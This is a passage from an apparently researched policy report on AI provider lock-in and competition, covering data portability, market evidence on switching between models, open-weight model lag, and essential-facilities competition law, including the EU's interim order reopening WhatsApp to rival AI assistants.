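It is too early to judge the European rules by how many customers move. The ban on switching charges has not taken effect, and AWS and Azure do not have to comply with the DMA until June 2027. In Britain, lower fees have made leaving cheaper, but that is not evidence that more customers have left. If proprietary software is the main obstacle, abolishing the fees may have little effect. The number of customers who switch, and the discounts others get by threatening to, would be much better evidence than the fees.

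Some people want to regulate the cloud as a full utility instead. Nie and colleagues argue for this because many ordinary activities depend on the cloud, and that dependence helps to explain why portability would not be enough. Someone who cannot claim a benefit during an outage gains nothing from the agency's right to move its data next month. Microsoft's outage of 12–14 November 2026, like the AWS outage of October 2025, affected many such services at once. Portability also leaves customers choosing among the same few large companies, whereas reliability standards and a duty to serve would protect them whichever company they chose.

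Portability rules have an advantage over utility regulation if the main problem is price, because a customer who can leave may get a better deal without a regulator having to work out what the service should cost. A government could also require portability first and add utility duties if portability failed.

### What could move between AI providers?

A portability rule for AI would work best for material that customers can store as ordinary files. This includes most of what they have written or collected, but not the model itself.

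| What the customer has built up | Can it move? | What would remain behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history and saved memories | Yes, as text | Conclusions the old system stores in its own format |
| Prompts | Yes, as text | Their fit with the old model's habits |
| Tests and training examples | Yes | Very little |
| Connections to other software | Mostly, with a shared standard | Logins, permissions and provider-specific features |
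| A fine-tuned closed model | No | The trained parameters |
| A model's behaviour | No | The way it answers and the mistakes it makes |
| Staff knowledge | Partly | Experience of one model's strengths and weaknesses |

Tests deserve more attention than they usually get. A hospital that keeps a thousand past cases with agreed answers can run them through a new model and see where it fails. The hospital may still need months to approve the replacement, because the new model can answer the same prompt differently, but it won't also have to create the tests. A portability rule could remove the approval work only by requiring both providers to offer the same model.

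Memory-import tools help individuals in a similar way. A user asks the old assistant to write down what it has stored about them and pastes the answer into the new one. Claude can import such summaries from rival assistants. This method is quick, but the old assistant may leave things out, and the user cannot easily check. A direct export of the stored records would be more reliable. Continuous transfer, which the DMA requires of gatekeepers, would be better still for people who use two assistants, because it could keep both up to date.

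Shared connection standards reduce the work of reconnecting tools. Suppose five assistants each need to work with 20 programs, such as calendars and databases. Without a standard, developers would have to build 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. With one, each assistant and each program needs to support the standard only once, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25 implementations. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, is one such standard. A company can keep the same connector to its customer database when it changes models, although it must still check that the new model uses the database correctly.

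Like telephone number portability, which lets people keep their number when they change company, these tools make switching easier but don't guarantee equivalent service. They reduce dependence on a particular provider, sometimes greatly, but not dependence on AI.

### Competition that lowers quality

Easier comparison and switching usually help consumers by lowering prices. But *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) shows that stronger price competition among deployers can leave consumers worse off. The paper analyzes a market in which two firms fine-tune the same provider's AI model and sell rival products. This is meant to represent companies such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both built legal assistants on OpenAI's models.

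Firm i's product has quality

qᵢ = α + Vᵢ

where α is the quality of the provider's model and Vᵢ is the amount of data the firm uses for fine-tuning. Demand for firm i's product, with j as its competitor, is

dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θₚ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)

Here p is price, θₚ measures how readily customers go to the cheaper product, and θ_q measures how readily they go to the better one. Preparing the data costs the firm c_V × Vᵢ², and the computing costs the provider c_F × Vᵢ². The provider sets its prices first, the firms choose how much to fine-tune, and then the firms set their own prices.

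A policy that makes prices easier to compare raises θₚ. The firms charge less, so they earn less from each improvement and have less reason to fine-tune. The provider lowers its fine-tuning price to encourage them, but this may not be enough. Qian and colleagues prove that the policy hurts consumers if c_F + 2c_V is below a certain threshold and helps them if it is above.

The equations can produce both results when only compute costs change. In this illustration, α = 0, θ_q = 1 and c_V = 0.82, while θₚ rises from 0.5 to 1. Consumer surplus is the value consumers get from the products beyond what they pay.

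| Compute cost | Price | Quality | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c_F = 0.1) | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.286 → 0.270 |
| High (c_F = 4) | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.120 → 0.140 |

When computing is cheap, the firms do a lot of fine-tuning, so consumers have a lot of quality to lose. They save 0.04 on the price but lose 0.06 in quality. When computing is expensive, the firms do little fine-tuning, and the lower price matters more. A policy that helps consumers today could therefore harm them as computing gets cheaper.

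In this model, stronger competition on quality always helps consumers, which is a reason for rules that make it easier to compare how well products work. It also raises the provider's profit and lowers deployers' profits, so start-ups may not welcome it. The benefits of government subsidies for computing exceed their cost only when compute and data costs are low, which is roughly the opposite of the conditions in which price competition helps.

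The model is more useful for assessing rules for applications than rules on switching between model providers. It has only one provider, which sells no application of its own, so nobody can switch models and the provider has no product to favour. A neutrality rule might assure deployers of access to the best model and so encourage them to compete on quality, or it might mainly bring in cheaper imitators. Qian and colleagues' result is a reason for regulators to watch quality as well as price after they introduce such a rule.

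Supporters of the three views disagree most about whether customers could leave a frontier provider once they had their data and paid no exit fee. If they could, price control would be hard to justify, but if the work of retraining staff and testing a new model still kept them from leaving, portability would not protect them. A related question is whether existing competition law could make a dominant provider supply a rival, or whether that needs a new rule. They also disagree about whether a provider has less reason to make its models safe when its customers cannot easily leave, and about how much harm follows when access suddenly stops. The case for full utility regulation also depends on whether such regulation served telephone and electricity customers better than competition did, and on whether an AI company with a duty to serve could still refuse a dangerous customer.

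## Can users switch? The evidence from the market

No published study seems to have followed AI customers over several years and counted how many changed providers, what it cost them, and how many wanted to change but couldn't. The closest evidence comes from marketplaces where developers buy access to many models, and from a few surveys.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, use two sets of records. They collected prices and usage from OpenRouter's public pages. They also had company-level data from Microsoft Azure for July 2023 to June 2025, which show how much each customer used each model. (Some of the researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon.)

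### Leaders change quickly

Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at about half early in the year, and Google's passed 40% by midyear. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

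Some of this turnover is customers upgrading to a newer model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell within days by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The release of Claude 4 Sonnet had a similar effect. Demirer and colleagues looked only at the 20 days on either side of each release, so they would have missed customers who switched later.

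Changes in companies' market shares are better evidence of switching between providers, but they can also come from new customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates that weekly use of OpenRouter grew about fourteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026. With that much growth, a company whose share fell from 50% to 20% would still serve more than five times as many tokens, and might not have lost any customers.

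### Most firms rely on one model

On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms that used several models sent over 90% of their tokens to one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mostly experimenting with the other models.

These figures count models rather than providers. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in this period, so a firm that sent hard questions to a large GPT model and easy ones to a small one would count as multi-homing even though it depended entirely on OpenAI. Conversely, a firm that bought GPT from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon would appear to use only one model. We therefore can't tell from the Azure data how many firms had a second provider.

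Sending 90% of its work to one model also doesn't prove that a firm is stuck with it, because a firm with a fully tested backup that it hardly ever needed would look the same. A later version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract doesn't mention multi-homing.

### Why pay ten times as much?

Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score on the Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of ability. The figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of price, in which being open lowers the result by about 2. Since e⁻² is about 0.135, an open model costs roughly 13.5% as much as an equally capable closed one. Even so, open models had only 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. They reached 45% in August and were back at 25%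 by December. (The paper's introduction puts their share consistently below 30%, which doesn't fit the August figure.)

Customers may have good reasons to pass up such a large saving even if they are free to switch, starting with quality that the index doesn't capture. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so two models with the same public score may not be equally good.

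Some customers also need a supplier that will sign a contract, keep data in a particular country and accept liability. Others will pay more for speed. A low price per token saves less if the model uses more tokens to finish the same job.

OpenRouter's design is another reason to doubt that lock-in explains most of the gap. Developers there can change models without a new contract or billing system, yet many still paid the higher price. They would have had to retest their prompts, but they faced few of the usual technical obstacles to switching.

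Customers don't always choose the cheapest host, even when the model is identical. Many companies host the same open-weight models on OpenRouter, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that raised its price by 10% lost only about 11% of its usage. One might have expected it to lose nearly all of it. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host automatically in some cases, which may explain part of this. Some customers may also not have noticed the higher price.

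OpenRouter data probably understate the switching costs customers face elsewhere, because the platform makes changing models easy. Many of its users work at start-ups building apps. According to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's AI use.

### The move to open models in 2026

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and a16z, described the market as having reached an equilibrium with open models at roughly 30% of usage. The balance soon shifted, with closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI falling from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call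 Volume on OpenRouter*. Among American businesses, Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to as much as 46% in one week by mid-2026, according to CNBC figures cited by Park.

These large changes don't show that customers abandoned the American companies, because use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled between January and July, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion. Much of the growth in open models must have been new work. Some customers have clearly switched, such as Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

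Estimates of the open-weight share depend heavily on the data source and the measure used. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, whose gateway, like OpenRouter, gives developers access to many models.

| What is counted | Source | Date | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues | August 2025 | 45% |
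| Tokens on OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | 25% |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | Kitson | August 2026 | 56% |
| Business usage | Menlo Ventures | Late 2026 | 19% |
| Business spending | Menlo Ventures | Late 2026 | 4% |

Part of the difference arises because one share is measured in tokens and the other in spending. If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones, 56% of tokens would be only about 11% of spending. The rest is probably due to differences between the customers, since a business that buys through a gateway has already made it easier to change models.

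### Which models compete with each other?

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimates where customers go when a price rises. The data cover 53 models from 11 companies over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' list prices hardly ever changed, so Lisk sorted each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and used the average price of each product. A simplified version of the equation is

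ln(sⱼ) − ln(s₀) = α ln(pⱼ) + σ ln(gⱼ) + other terms

Here sⱼ is product j's share of the market, s₀ is the share that buys outside OpenRouter, pⱼ is the product's price, and gⱼ is its share of its own group, either open or closed models. The number α measures how strongly customers respond to price. The number σ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more customers stay within a group when they switch.

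Lisk estimates α at −0.21 and σ at 0.78. With these estimates, a product that raises its price by 10% loses about 8% of its usage. A typical rival in the same group gains about 1.3%, while a typical product in the other group gains less than 0.1%. Substitution is about 15 times stronger within groups than between groups.

The 15-to-1 ratio is more reliable than the 8%. Lisk had to assume a size for the market outside OpenRouter, and assuming a smaller one raises the loss from 8% to 11% but hardly changes the ratio. The 8% figure is a little odd, because a company that lost so few customers could increase its revenue by charging more. Either customers are more sensitive to price than the 8% suggests, or companies are keeping prices low to win customers, as the theory of switching costs predicts for a growing market.

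The equation also can't separate lock-in from preference. When prices rose, a bank that wants a contract with a large American company would stay with closed models, and so would a start-up that can't afford to rewrite its software. Lisk didn't test whether some closed providers are harder to leave than others. The data end in February 2026, before most of the move to open models, so the divide between the groups may have weakened since.

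### Individual users

*Beyond Benchmarks* has the best survey figures on individuals. Its main sample had 237 people, of whom 170 gave complete answers about the assistants they had used in the past six months. Only 17.6% of those 170 had used just one, and more than half had used three or more.

This probably overstates how freely people in general move between assistants. The researchers recruited mostly through technology forums on Reddit, and about 80% of respondents used AI daily. They also counted someone who tried a second assistant once in six months as using two.

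People who have a second assistant won't necessarily leave the first. The researchers asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Thirty said they would keep their plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and ten would stop using AI tools. Even in this enthusiastic group, only a fifth expected to switch, though people often don't do what they say they will in surveys. The ten who said they would stop gave the only answers in these studies that bear directly on dependence on AI itself, since the other measurements track movement from one model to another.

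People also seem to favour the assistant they started with. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. The researchers suggest that the first assistant people use sets their expectations. People who started with a rival may also have chosen it because it suited them better.

### Old versions stay in use

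Customers do not always switch when a better model appears. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests for open-weight models through AI Ping, a service that directs requests to different hosts. In the last quarter of 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which the researchers count together, still received more requests than the newer V3.2. People also kept using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after later Qwen models came out.

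Li and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of inertia, because one quarter's figures don't show whether the same customers stayed put. Establishing that would require following individual customers before and after a release. They suggest that a business that has tested a version and adjusted its prompts to it has a good reason to keep it. That would be a switching cost, even when the newer model comes from the same company.

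Users of an open-weight model can stay with an old version because any host can keep running it after the developer stops, while customers of a closed model must leave when the provider retires it. But hosts of the same open model differ in speed, the length of text they accept and how they report errors, so moving between hosts also takes some testing. The savings can justify that work. Li and colleagues calculate that sending requests for one Qwen model to the best available host would have cost 38% less than buying from the official supplier.

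### How far behind are open-weight models?

Users can realistically leave a closed provider for an open-weight model only if the open model is good enough. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, so it roughly matched the best closed models of early September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

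Epoch AI reports a similar average lag of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The lag is longer in some fields, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. It was longer still in the early years. SemiAnalysis finds that no open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the first months of ChatGPT, until July 2024.

For many customers a delay of three or four months hardly matters. A firm that was happy with its closed model in the summer could probably do the same work with an open one by December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues that either kind of model can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. But this claim is based on the length of task that a model completes half the time, a success rate far too low for most businesses.

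The saving is also smaller than average for the best open models. Mozilla found in September that the leading open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model, a 40% discount, compared with the 87% discount that Demirer and colleagues found across the market.

### What happened when Kimi K3 appeared

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot promised to publish the weights, which would let customers run a model nearly equal to the leading ones without depending on its developer.

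Kimi K3's token prices were 70% lower than Fable 5's, but running all the Intelligence Index tests cost only 57% less ($2,437 against $5,631), partly because Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model. It was also less than half as fast as Fable 5.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets* argues that incumbents had other protection. Businesses buy a working service, and the model is only part of it. A company using Claude Code, for example, has set its permissions and connected it to the systems that build and test its software. Published weights don't replace this setup, and they don't come with customer support or a supplier that a hospital can hold to a contract. Investors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Shares in two other Chinese model developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%, while contracts tracking the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and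 5%. Other news, including the war with Iran, also affected prices in those days, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The most practical obstacle was a shortage of computing power. Within days, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. Even a customer who was ready to leave an American provider and faced no other switching costs might have been unable to subscribe. This would be a much bigger problem if a leading provider raised its prices sharply and a large share of its customers tried to leave together. Rivals would need spare capacity for all of them, which takes time to build.

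Publishing weights eases this problem because other companies can host the model. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a version compressed to four bits per parameter would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, and few customers could run that themselves. A few days later, Anthropic also gave customers a reason to stay by releasing Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the index. Moonshot's successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked seventh by usage in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December.

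### Who can leave?

People who use an assistant for separate questions can usually switch providers. Switching is harder for someone who relies on years of stored memories. The survey asked Reddit users what they might do, but it didn't measure the effect of losing those memories. A representative survey that also recorded what people did after a real price rise would be far more useful.

Small developers seem to be the most free to switch, especially if they already buy through a marketplace. Most of the work of switching is probably testing, and longer or harder tasks need more of it. An open alternative that is three months behind may not be good enough for a developer whose product depends on having the best coding model.

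Large firms are probably the most locked in of the three, though the evidence is indirect. They have more systems to reconnect, more staff to retrain and longer approval processes, and open-weight models account for only a small share of business spending. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Cloud companies could provide much more evidence, but Lambert has not seen Amazon or Microsoft break down usage by type of model.

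There is hardly any evidence on whether governments can switch. Their choice is often narrower, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted similar restrictions that July. A government could run Chinese weights on its own computers without sending any data to China, but it would still have to check the model for hidden flaws. A government that ruled out Chinese models would face the six-month lag of Amazon's Ergo instead of Kimi's three-month lag. Renewal records for the one-dollar deals with American agencies would help show how much bargaining power those agencies have kept.

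Model retirements could provide the best test of lock-in for business customers, because these customers then have to test a replacement whether they stay with their provider or leave. Providers and cloud companies could publish anonymised figures on how many customers chose the successor model, how many left, and what each option cost. If nearly everyone stayed even when a rival's model was cheaper and did as well on the customers' own tests, that would be much stronger evidence of lock-in than the price gap on OpenRouter.

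## Would competition law treat a frontier model as an essential facility?

A start-up that loses access to a model and cannot find a good substitute might ask a court to make the provider supply it. It would probably rely on the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must sometimes give rivals access to something they need and cannot duplicate. American courts developed the doctrine in disputes over railway bridges, power lines and telephone networks, though the Supreme Court has never endorsed it by name. European courts are more willing to order access, and a 2025 judgment about an app for charging electric cars may matter more for AI than any of the American cases.

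### The American cases

About two dozen railways met at St Louis in the early twentieth century. Fourteen of them controlled the association that owned the bridges, ferry and terminals they all needed to cross the Mississippi. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court found that other railways had no practical way to build their own crossing. It ordered the owners to let any railway join on reasonable terms, and to serve those that did not join on nearly equal terms.

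The Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity to hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns wanted to run their own electricity systems, it refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that these refusals were illegal monopolisation. A federal agency already regulated Otter Tail but had no authority to make it carry other suppliers' power.

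The usual statement of the doctrine comes from a federal appeals court in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). AT&T had refused to connect some of MCI's long-distance services to its local telephone networks, which MCI could not sensibly have rebuilt. The court required a competitor to prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. The competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
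3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. Providing the facility is feasible.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), its leading case on refusals to deal, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company without relying on the essential facilities doctrine. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* recounts how the company, which owned three of Aspen's four ski areas, withdrew from a joint pass it had long sold with Highlands, the owner of the fourth. The company then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets and turned down vouchers it could have exchanged for their full cash value. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5% to 11% over four years. An appeals court treated the joint pass as an essential facility. The Supreme Court instead reasoned that the jury could have found that the company gave up immediate profits to weaken a smaller rival.

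Later courts have read *Aspen* narrowly. In *FTC v. Facebook*, a federal court required proof that the monopolist had previously dealt with the rival voluntarily and still sold the same product to similar customers. The monopolist must also have given up short-term profit, and an anticompetitive end must be the "only conceivable rationale" for doing so. Slawson concludes that almost any other explanation will defeat the claim.

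#### Areeda's criticism and *Trinko*

In 1989 Phillip Areeda, a Harvard law professor, called the essential facilities doctrine an epithet in need of limiting principles. He argued that forced sharing should be exceptional, because a company has less reason to build something valuable if it must share it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. He said courts should order sharing only where it would substantially improve competition, and never where they could not supervise the result. Supervision includes setting the price and quality of access and revising both as costs change. Areeda thought a regulatory agency should handle the problem if this meant running a business day to day.

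The Supreme Court drew on this criticism in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law already required Verizon to share parts of its local telephone network, and regulators had penalised it for serving competitors badly. A law firm that was a customer of one of those competitors sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost. The Court wrote that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it in this case. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where an agency can compel sharing and set its terms.

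No American agency has that power over AI models, so an AI company couldn't yet use this last argument. But the Court also worried about weaker incentives to invest, judges acting as central planners, and negotiations that might help competitors collude, and these concerns all apply to AI.

### The European cases

In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The European Court of Justice held that such a claim could succeed only if the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper and had no objective justification, and if the network was indispensable. The newspaper could still sell through shops and the post, which were real alternatives even if less convenient.

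The Court also rejected the argument that the newspaper was too small to afford its own network. Its publisher would have had to show that a second network was uneconomic even for a publisher about as large as the owner of the first. A start-up with 20 employees cannot train a frontier model, but under *Bronner* that would not be enough to make an existing model an essential facility if a company of OpenAI's size could train one.

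*Microsoft* (2007) relaxed the conditions somewhat. Microsoft had withheld technical information that rivals needed to make their server software work well with Windows. Some of those rivals were still in business, and Microsoft argued that they faced no real threat of elimination. The court held that the European Commission did not have to wait until they were gone. A refusal could be illegal if it was likely to eliminate effective competition and leave rivals only small niches.

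The Court of Justice went further in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Google had refused to make its in-car system work with the Italian company Enel X's app for finding and booking charging points. The Court held that the indispensability condition does not apply when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use as well as itself. It can then be enough that access would make the outside app more attractive to consumers. The owner may still refuse if access would be technically impossible or endanger the platform's security, and it may charge an appropriate fee.

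### A start-up refused a leading model

Suppose a start-up sells a legal assistant that runs on the best available model. The model's provider then launches its own legal assistant and ends the start-up's access to the model. The start-up sues in an American court that accepts the *MCI* test.

A plaintiff would first have to prove that the provider has a monopoly. In *Alcoa* (1945), an influential appeals court decision, Judge Learned Hand considered 90% of a market enough, 60% or 64% doubtful, and 33% clearly too little. Even Anthropic, with an estimated 55% of business spending on API access, would fall short by Hand's rough guide, and its share would be weaker evidence of lasting power because the market leader changes often.

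The start-up might argue that once it had built its product around one provider's model, that provider's supply was a market of its own. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that owners of Kodak copiers might be so locked in that parts for those machines formed a separate market. That reasoning is the closest American antitrust law comes to Sitaraman's idea of a functional monopoly. But lower courts have usually limited *Kodak* to cases in which the seller changed its policy after customers had committed. A start-up whose contract allowed termination at short notice would probably struggle to show that losing access came as a surprise.

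The next difficulty is duplication. The start-up can't build a comparable model, because training one would cost billions of dollars, but it doesn't need to if it can buy access to one from Google or OpenAI, or run an open-weight model that is a few months behind. Courts do not usually call a facility essential when reasonable alternatives exist, even if they cost more or work less well. The start-up would need evidence that the alternatives made its product unsellable, such as tests in which they missed clauses that a lawyer must catch.

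Refusal would be easy to prove after an outright cut-off, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI have imposed on customers linked to rivals. It would be harder to prove if the provider only charged more or slowed its responses. A court might treat a prohibitive price as a refusal, but *linkLine* makes ordinary complaints about a wholesale price very difficult. A start-up that had been a customer would have a better case under *Aspen* than one the provider had never served.

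Supplying the model is usually feasible, since the provider already sells it over the internet. It may not be when computing power is short, because serving the start-up would mean serving other customers less. A shortage also undermines a claim based on *Aspen*, because a provider that can sell the same capacity to another customer at the same price gives up no profit by refusing. Evidence that the start-up had used the model for fraud, or to train a rival model in breach of the provider's terms, would give the provider a further reason to refuse.

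An essential-facilities claim would probably fail while several near-equal models exist, mainly because there is no monopoly and a start-up refused access to one model can use another. The claim could succeed if one provider pulled far ahead and kept its lead. For example, one model might be able to prepare a company's accounts unaided while every other model still needed an accountant to check each entry. If that remained true for three years, and well-funded rivals had tried and failed to catch up, both the monopoly and the difficulty of duplicating the model would be much easier to prove. The strongest plaintiff would be a former customer of a provider that had spare capacity and still sold the model to everyone except its competitors.

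A frontier model's provider could weaken an essential-facility claim by using the model only in its own products. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court distinguished *Aspen* partly because the ski company already sold its tickets to the public, whereas Verizon shared the disputed parts of its network only because a law required it. A model kept in-house would look more like Verizon's network. American law might therefore help rivals least when they most need access.

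#### The same claim in Europe

*Android Auto* could make it easier for a European start-up to claim access to a model. A model provider's API exists so that other companies can build products on it, which is close to the kind of platform the judgment covers. If the judgment applies, the start-up would have to prove that the provider was dominant, but not that its model was indispensable.

European law also sets a lower threshold for dominance. Since *AKZO* (1991), courts have treated a 50% market share as evidence of dominance, except in unusual circumstances. Anthropic's 55% exceeds that, though the estimate comes from a survey of American businesses, and a European authority would want to see that the share had lasted. It is also uncertain whether *Android Auto* would apply. That case concerned making an app work with a platform, and a provider could argue that supplying the model on which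 a whole product runs is a bigger obligation. If a court agreed, the start-up would have to meet the stricter conditions of *Bronner* and would probably lose for much the same reasons as in America.

### Refusing cloud capacity

A model developer that cannot rent enough computing power would face some of the same problems. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together dominate the cloud market, but none has a monopoly alone. *Terminal Railroad* also involved shared control, but those railways had joined a common association. If three cloud companies each turned down the same developer for their own reasons, there would be no agreement for a court to strike down.

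Building a substitute is extremely expensive, but possible for the largest developers. Sharing is less feasible than it was for the St Louis railroad bridge. A bridge with spare room can carry another train without harming the others, but a full data centre can take a new customer only by cutting someone else's capacity.

Slawson considers what would happen if Microsoft became dominant in cloud computing. If it stopped supplying every AI developer except OpenAI despite having spare capacity, the developers would win easily, because Microsoft would be abandoning existing customers and giving up profits that it could recover only by driving them out of the market. But if Microsoft took their capacity for its own AI division and greatly improved its model, it would win just as easily, because it would be competing on quality. The case is harder if Microsoft takes the capacity and its model barely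 improves. Microsoft would probably still win under the *Facebook* standard, because the hope of a better model would be a conceivable rationale.

Investigators might look at how much a model improved as the company put more computing power into it. If the improvement had stopped and the company could have sold the extra capacity at a good profit, it would have to explain why it didn't. Companies can keep such results secret, so Slawson proposes making them disclose training results. This would work only if officials had enough expertise to tell a real plateau from a failed experiment, and even the company may not know which it is.

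### AI assistants on WhatsApp

The doctrine's clearest test in AI so far concerns access to customers rather than access to a model. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, lets businesses connect their systems to it through the WhatsApp for Business API. AI companies used this API to offer assistants, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller rivals such as Luzia, inside the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced a ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants, and from 15 January 2026 its own assistant, Meta AI, was the only one left.

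Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating Meta for giving Meta AI a prominent place in WhatsApp. On 25 November 2025 it extended the case to the new terms and began proceedings for interim measures (temporary orders that apply during an investigation), according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. In December the authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms. The European Commission opened its own case that month and extended it to Italy in April 2026. The Italian authority then lost its jurisdiction and closed its case in June, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*.

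Meta let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp in March 2026 for a fee. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta also offered a free month in May. Neither offer satisfied the European Commission, which ordered Meta on 9 June to restore free access on the terms that applied before the ban. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission provisionally found that Meta had been dominant in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, that it had refused access to infrastructure it had developed for third parties and previously opened to them, and that the fee had the same effect as the ban.

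These findings fit the *MCI* test much better than the claim against a model provider does. People use WhatsApp because their friends do, so a rival cannot duplicate it just by spending money. Meta's refusal was explicit. There was also little doubt that Meta could feasibly provide access, since it only had to go back to what it had been doing, as Ribera (2026) pointed out in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*.

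The difficult issue is whether AI assistants need WhatsApp at all, since anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* expects the final decision to depend partly on whether access is indispensable or merely attractive. It adds that an authority can condemn the withdrawal of existing access more easily than a first refusal. Wolters Kluwer instead applies *Android Auto*, which would make indispensability irrelevant and Meta's terms probably illegal in themselves. That seems the better reading because Meta built the interface for outside businesses, though Meta could reply that it intended the interface for airlines and shops to talk to their customers, not for distributing rival assistants.

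Meta has a better argument about price. It complains that OpenAI and other very large companies now get free use of a product that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Ribera called the fee economically unsustainable for competitors but gave no figures. Even if the fee was far too high, a fair price might be more than zero, and *Android Auto* allows appropriate payment. The Commission avoided calculating that price during the investigation by restoring the old terms, but Areeda's concern about supervising access will return if the final decision permits a fee.

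The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The appeal has some precedent. In 2001 the court suspended a similar order against IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, within a few months. The Commission published its full decision in October, rejecting Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation continues.

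An American court would probably have been less sympathetic. In *Facebook*, the FTC also complained that a Meta platform shut out potential competitors, and its refusal-to-deal claim failed. The companies that had offered assistants on WhatsApp could at least point to an existing relationship with Meta. But they had used WhatsApp free of charge, so they would struggle to show that Meta gave up any profit by ending the relationship.

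### From court orders to standing rules

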